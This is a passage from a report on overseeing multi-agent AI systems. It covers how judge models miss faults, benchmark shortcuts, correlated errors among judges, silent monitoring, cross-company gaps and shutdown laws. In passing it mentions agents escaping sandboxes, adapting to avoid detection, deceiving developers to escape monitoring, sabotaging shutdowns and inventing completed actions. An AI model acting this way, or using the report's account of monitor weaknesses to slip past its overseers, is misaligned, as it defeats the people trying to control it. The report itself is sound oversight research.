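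Another option is to select the suspicious steps first and show the judge only those. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models tend to get worse at finding the step that caused a failure as the run gets longer. A filter that picked out unusual steps and their surroundings raised the accuracy of six methods by an average of 7.7 percentage points and reduced token use. But if every step of a harmful chain looks ordinary, the filter may discard the steps the judge needs to compare.

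Some models cannot process a whole run. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, a model built to flag unsafe text, accepts at most 8,192 tokens, so full runs were too long and the evaluation failed. The run in the example is almost five times that length. Splitting it into pieces and flagging the run if any piece looks unsafe would bring back the single-step check that the judge was supposed to replace.

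Good results on short runs also don't guarantee good results on long ones. *ATBench* (2026) contains 1,000 runs, about half of them unsafe, and is designed so that some risks appear only after a delay. People checked all the labels. But its runs average about 4,000 tokens, a tenth of the length of the 20-step example.

### How judges perform on ordinary failures

Most agent failures involve no attacker, so they are a fair test of whether judges can follow a run. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs from a simulated refund desk, then tested judges on 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, such as those where the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility, the agent's final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run.

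A small open model that read only the customer's request and the final reply could not distinguish runs with these faults from correct ones. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, that rate would make almost half of the alarms false.

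The judge's instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was asked only whether the reply was sound, it caught 138 of the 200 faults. Even when told to check each step, it usually missed promises that the agent had made up. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription, although no step had done so. The judge went through all the steps and approved the run. Of four invented sentences, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs.

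Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi let the same model run the refund desk for 60 episodes, and a rule checker found fault with 13. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13. This was a small test of one weak model, and a leading model would probably do better, but it is a good reason to test a judge on the mistakes a company's own agents make.

Stronger models still have trouble explaining failures. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the logs of 126 runs that had failed without any planted fault, and asked each to name the decisive step. GPT-5.5 did best, with 45% correct, against 12% for random guessing. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45% and 50% in repeated trials. The task revealed that each run had failed, which a judge in real use would not be told. A judge that names the wrong step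 might still reject the run, but it is less useful to an operator who has to decide what to cancel and what to keep.

### Scores that come from shortcuts

A judge can also perform well for reasons unrelated to harm. Performance is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

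Hu and Wang trained a classifier on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe, and gave it only the length of each run. It scored 0.940, about 96% of the score of a classifier given the full content, and 0.895 on subjects left out of the training data. When Hu and Wang matched harmful and harmless runs by length, the score fell to 0.5. A bank that chose a judge by its R-Judge score might therefore get one that mostly measures length. Such a judge might fail to flag K, which was exactly as long as a legitimate job to resend 400 payments.

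Zhao and colleagues found similar shortcuts in their own data. In one set of agent configurations, the tool needed for the task always came first in the list, so a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest made no mistakes. In a set of software-repair runs, the failed runs were shorter. A model that used only size scored 0.794 after the first quarter of each run, and adding information about how the steps depended on one another did not clearly improve the score. This early warning would not work in live use, because nobody knows when a run is a quarter done until it is over. On customer-service runs, where length helped little, none of the methods reached 0.70, even with the complete log.

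Testing a judge on matched pairs removes many of these shortcuts. Mohammadi takes the share of faulty runs that a judge flags and subtracts the share it flags of the correct versions of those runs, so a judge that relies on length or flags everything gets no credit. For the bank, a good pair would be two identical jobs to resend 400 payments, one copied from a halted job and the other from a job that never started.

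### A perfect score on ten plans

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested judgment of whole plans in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a study presented at a 2026 symposium of the AAAI, an AI research society. They report that in 10 of 14 office scenarios, an orchestrator's plan broke company policy although each subtask passed its checks. A model that judged the whole plan flagged all 10 of these plans and none of 8 harmless ones.

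The perfect detection score proves little, because a plan counted as one of the ten only if the same judge had called it unsafe. The count would have excluded any harmful plan the judge missed. A different model had rated these ten plans and four others as likely violations, and the judge was uncertain about the four. If all 14 broke policy, the judge caught 71% of them. But the other model also wrongly flagged many harmless plans, so the judge's true detection rate is unknown. Measuring it would require independent labels from people who had not seen the judge's verdicts.

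The eight harmless plans are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. With zero false alarms in eight cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence.

Ahad and colleagues also ran fixed data-flow rules, which looked for combinations such as a bulk download followed by an external delivery and were not part of the criterion for counting a case. The rules flagged nine of the ten plans and none of the eight harmless ones, so most of the plans did contain a pattern visible across subtasks. But a language model could also find something suspicious in a single subtask in all 14 scenarios. Better checks on single steps might therefore have caught many of these plans, and the study is weaker evidence of purely compositional harm than its headline figure suggests.

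### When several judges make the same mistake

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to use several. For safety tests, Lu proposes diverse supervisors, which may be models, people or both. Each receives the proposed tool call, the assigned task, the agent's permissions and the history of the run. One might check whether the action stays within the agent's permissions while another considers its effects on other agents and systems. They reach their findings separately before anyone compares them. A control outside the agent then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person.

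Adding supervisors takes more computing, time and human attention. Lu also warns that supervisors may rely on the same wrong information or miss the same risk, so their agreement alone does not show that an action is safe. Lu therefore wants designers to specify in advance when activity must stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel contains about as much independent evidence as

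k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

separate judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. When they agreed unanimously they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

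The same correlation would seriously weaken a pair of judges at a bank. If each judge misses 20% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, 4% of the plans get past both. With a correlation of 0.391, about 10% do.

Shared training may explain why judges make the same mistakes, but the evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On one dataset, models from the same family shared more mistakes than models from different families, but on another they did not. Mixing families is still a sensible precaution, though a bank shouldn't assume that it makes the judges independent. Neither study tested judges on agents' runs, where the overlap in mistakes could be larger or smaller.

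Asking the same model several times helps even less. In Mohammadi's tests, a majority vote over three answers from one model tripled the time per run without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and all three answers had missed 32 of them.

Giving supervisors different evidence probably matters more than using different models. If three supervisors from three companies all read B's instruction and the text of K, they are all likely to approve it. A single supervisor that reads the payment ledger can find the 240 debts that agent A has already paid.

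The same problem affects systems that send only uncertain cases to a person. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026), copies of one model reviewed 112 chatbot answers about self-harm in stages, with separate roles for medical safety, business risk and law. A single reviewer sent about 17 answers to people, while the simplest staged version sent fewer than one on average. The staged version also labelled an average of one unsafe answer as safe, compared with 0.2 for the single reviewer, although that difference is within the margin of error.

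The bank would do better to send a plan to a person because of what the plan does, such as restarting a halted job or paying several hundred people, than because the judge is uncertain. A judge without the record of the halt would have approved K with confidence. The person would still need help with the comparison. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who had the full log approved about a third of the requests that broke the user's rules.

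### Watching without telling the agent

A judge that reads during the run can send its findings to the agent or report them only to the people in charge. Lu's silent monitoring takes the second approach so that the agent cannot adapt to the findings. A silent monitor also does not question the agent or change its inputs or rewards.

This lets evaluators follow a problem as it develops. If an agent escapes from an inner sandbox but is still inside a secure outer one, they may keep the run going to see whether the agent recruits another. They have to stop the run if it could affect real systems, exceeds the agreed limits or becomes impossible to monitor properly. For selected high-risk runs, Lu suggests recording more detail and flagging more doubtful events, though this would give reviewers more work.

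A silent monitor cannot correct the agent by sharing its findings. At the bank, a silent monitor that recognised K as a copy of a halted job could not tell agent B to leave K alone. It would need a direct connection to the payment tool or the shutdown controller. The bank also has less reason to wait and watch than an evaluator, because every payment in K reaches a real customer. An agent may still work out that it is being monitored, so Lu requires that the controls work even if the agent changes its behaviour to avoid detection.

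## When the chain crosses company boundaries

The remedies described so far assume that the bank owns both agents, the queue and the payment tool. Suppose a separate payments company runs the tool. Agent B still copies the halted job J into job K, but the payments company now receives K as a request from the bank, with valid credentials, to pay 400 people.

| Protection | If the bank owns the tool | If the payments company owns the tool |
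|---|---|---|
| Task lineage | The tool can trace a request back through the bank's records | The trail ends at the boundary, and K looks like new work |
| Record of halted tasks | The tool looks up J before each payment | The tool cannot reach the bank's record |
| Data-flow labels | K carries J's label | The payments company's software ignores the label |
| Ledger | Each payment appears beside the debt it settles | The bank has the debts and the payments company has the payments |
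| Right to stop | The bank can stop K partway through | The bank can only ask, and the payments company cannot tell which requests to refuse |

The payments company might notice that K repeats 240 recent payments. But people often receive the same amount twice for good reasons, such as two identical invoices, and only the bank knows what it owes.

The bank can regain most of this protection by checking K against its own records before the request leaves its network. This check no longer works if agent B belongs to a contractor with its own login at the payments company. Each company could then pass an honest audit of its own records, because the evidence is split among them. The bank knows that an operator halted J, the contractor has the log showing that B copied J, and the payments company has the list of people who were paid twice.

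Even when companies share records, they can misread them if they use words differently. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different things in practice at each company. If the bank marks J as "halted" and the contractor uses that word for jobs that resume the next morning, passing on the status would not prevent K.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

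Control over stopping a running agent is just as divided. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt it: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. A model provider, a cloud company, the agent's owner and an electricity company may each control at least one of these. None of the laws and policies Perez examined provides for a halt at several of them at once.

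### The gap in monitoring and the proposed controls

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers, based on the weakest governance shared by any two agents that interact. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority covers them all. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

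The bank and the payments company have a contract, so they could build a federated system. Its main weakness would be what Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap. An organisation can have complete records of its own agents and still miss a harmful pattern they contribute to. For instance, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three stations competed, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Each station's records might have shown only a sensible response to its competitors' prices.

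Those algorithms were not language-model agents, but the case shows a problem with voluntary monitoring. The stations whose data would have exposed the pattern were profiting from it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared rules to require participants to report incidents to one another and send data to a monitor that covers all their agents. Without such reports, a company may have to work out why something went wrong when another participant already knows.

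To reconstruct events afterwards, each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions. Common identities and a shared log that reveals tampering would link those records across companies. A signature shows that a company vouches for a record, but it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

Other proposed controls work before a transaction is final. The agents on both sides would state the terms in a fixed format, and a waiting period would give people time to object. Circuit breakers would pause activity automatically when some shared measure passed a limit. Participants would also test their agents together, since no company can accurately simulate another's agents.

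Companies have tried parts of this. In 2025, Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, ran a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase. The payments company would learn from a similar system that an agent had sent K, but not that K was a copy of J.

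Much of the rest is missing, especially in open environments. Technical standards for agent identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues them. Public incident databases mostly capture failures that are already public, and companies have a reputational reason not to disclose the others. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues also find that operators have no forum for acting jointly, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if halting a failure interrupted other people's business.

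### What the 2010 flash crash led to

Share trading faced a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when US prices collapsed, wiping out roughly $1 trillion, and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues note that algorithmic trading was a suspected contributor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, took almost five months to publish their full account. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, which kept records in different formats and did not have synchronized clocks. No common identifier linked a customer's orders at different brokers.

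In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to create the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records when each order for a US-listed share or option is created, changed, transferred, cancelled or executed, along with the broker and a code for the customer. An order that passes through five firms therefore has one connected history, which is close to task lineage across company boundaries.

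The trail was slow and expensive to build. Brokers began reporting only in June 2020, and by the mid-2020s the central system cost roughly $200 million a year, on top of what brokers spent on their own reporting. It was designed for shares and options, not futures, even though the regulators traced the crash partly to one fund's automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts. Brokers' clocks may also be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, so regulators can't reliably use the trail to tell which of two events at different brokers came first if they were less than a tenth of a second apart.

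Brokers also have until the next morning to report, which is too late to stop anything. If the payments company sends two payments a second, it finishes sending K in 200 seconds. A much simpler control helped to end the fall in 2010. The futures exchange automatically paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, after which prices stabilised. The pause did not depend on anyone knowing the cause. Similarly, the payments company could hold any large batch that repeats many recent payments and ask the bank about it, even without access to the bank's records. This would delay some legitimate batches, but K would be checked before it could go out.

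### What the 2003 blackout led to

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed shortly after 2.14 p.m. without the utility's operators noticing. A neighbouring utility phoned about a brief fault on one of FirstEnergy's lines, but the operators had received no alarm and dismissed the report. Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and shut off.

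The regional coordinator should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, but its software for estimating the state of the grid was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had turned off its automatic updates to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on. Just before 4.06 p.m. another line failed, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes. The joint US-Canadian task force concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed might have prevented the blackout.

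A 2005 law passed by Congress made reliability standards mandatory. Each region now has a reliability coordinator that must monitor its own area and relevant parts of neighbouring ones, and must ensure that someone assesses current conditions at least every 30 minutes. The coordinator can order utilities to act, even to cut off customers, and the utilities must comply unless the order is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The coordinator therefore has both a wide view and the authority to act on it, but nobody has both for the chain through the bank, the contractor and the payments company.

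Formal arrangements for monitoring across systems are not always enough. In September 2011, a disturbance in the American Southwest left about 2.7 million customers without power within 11 minutes. Investigators again found that operators knew too little about conditions on neighbouring systems.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Share orders have a standard form, and regulators can compel every registered broker to report them. But agents may send each other free text, and some belong to people who aren't registered with any regulator. Grid operators have maps of their lines, and their meters measure power flow regardless of what anyone reports. But agents can create new links in the middle of a task, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared software store.

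Speed is another difference. FirstEnergy's operators had well over an hour between losing their alarms and the final collapse, while K could run from start to finish nine times between two half-hourly assessments. A person at a coordination centre could not review each batch in time, so the first response would have to be automatic.

The comparison works best for payments, which have standard formats and pass through a limited number of licensed companies. Orders for goods are harder, because a monitor would need to detect whether two differently worded orders are for the same thing. Neither sector offers much of a model for open-ended work between strangers on the internet.

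### Whom the laws cover

Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to the company that develops or offers the model, while the EU's financial rules apply mainly to the bank and its suppliers. No law or bill in the table makes anyone responsible for a whole chain.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who has duties | How it treats the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models | Excludes some harm caused in combination with other software |
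| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Requires reports on incidents, but not a record of linked tasks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Companies that sell access to very costly AI systems | Requires notice to operators and users after a shutdown order |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force | Financial firms and some of their technology suppliers | Maps contracts, including some subcontracts |
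| EU AI Act | Being phased in | Providers and deployers of AI systems, among others | Requires some neighbouring parties to notify each other |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is the first US law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require these reports from a bank that only uses such a model.

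The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm. Harm from a chain can still meet the definition, but when the harm comes from the combination, each company may argue that its own part was too small to count.

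The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Perez notes that both state laws cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but neither gives anyone the power to interrupt that model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would add such a power. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million in computing to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. These could include companies that build such a system into their own products, as well as developers. After an incident such as sabotage of a shutdown or at least $100 million in unintended damage, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to suspend an account, stop the model or shut the system down. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would verify this.

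If agents A and B both ran on a covered model, such an order could stop both agents, but not payments the payments company had already accepted. The double payment would also fall far below the damage threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a larger gap. The bill excludes both incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, yet the attack on Hugging Face began in a test with an unreleased model.

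DORA, which has applied since January 2025, comes closest to covering a chain of companies. Banks in the EU must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and must secure the right to inspect and audit suppliers that support a critical function. European authorities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical, and named 19 in November 2025. As a last resort, a national authority can require banks to suspend their use of such a supplier.

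But the register links contracts rather than tasks, so if the payments company counts as a technology supplier, the register shows that the bank depends on it but not that K came from J. An agent that belongs to a customer isn't a supplier, so the register wouldn't cover it. Banks must also report major technology incidents, usually within a day of discovering them, but 240 duplicate payments would probably be too few to qualify.

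The EU AI Act requires a deployer that finds a risk in a high-risk system to suspend its own use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perez objects that each duty connects only two neighbouring parties, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its legal provider, although the original company still runs the model and is better able to stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention routine payments, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the bank's agents anyway.

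### Privacy, trade secrets and concentrated power

A joint record of payments would show who pays whom, so thieves would want it and officials would be tempted to misuse it. Critics raised the same objection to the Consolidated Audit Trail, and in 2025 the SEC exempted brokers from reporting individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. Records of agents' messages could reveal even more. Reid and colleagues report that agents routinely disclose private information they were told to withhold, for instance when explaining why someone is unavailable.

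A monitor doesn't always need such details. To find the duplicates, the companies could replace each debt with a code and compare only the codes. The codes would need a secret key. Otherwise, if debts have eight-digit numbers, anyone who knew the coding method could try all 100 million possibilities on a laptop. Reid and colleagues also suggest cryptographic certificates that let an agent prove, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance. Such methods can protect privacy well when the companies know what to look for, but they are less useful for investigating an unfamiliar failure.

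Companies also worry that shared records would expose their prices, suppliers and methods. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the removal as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It also exempts their incident reports from public-records requests. These protections can leave the next company in the chain uninformed. From 2027, California will publish only anonymised annual summaries, which would not help a payments company that must decide immediately whether to hold a batch. A better compromise would be to send affected companies a short warning that identifies the task and the danger, and show the full record only to an investigator.

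The objection to concentrated power is harder to answer. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that officials probably couldn't use a kill switch quickly in a real emergency and are more likely to misuse it. Thierer also fears that companies would do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. It cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and one did not return worldwide until 1 July. Any company whose agents relied on those models had to replace them or stop running those agents.

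The AI Kill Switch Act has some safeguards against misuse. Orders must be proportionate, the Secretary must report them to Congress, and a company can appeal to a federal court. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers. But an order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it, which can take five days, so a mistaken shutdown could do considerable damage before anyone reversed it.

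Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible today. He recommends that companies control their own agents and block outside ones that misbehave. A joint monitor could support this approach if it had the right to watch the whole chain and warn companies, while each company kept the right to stop its own part. No official could then shut down the whole chain, but its safety would depend on every company taking warnings seriously. FirstEnergy's operators dismissed a warning they received by phone, so the rules should at least require a company to pause the disputed work until it has checked the warning.
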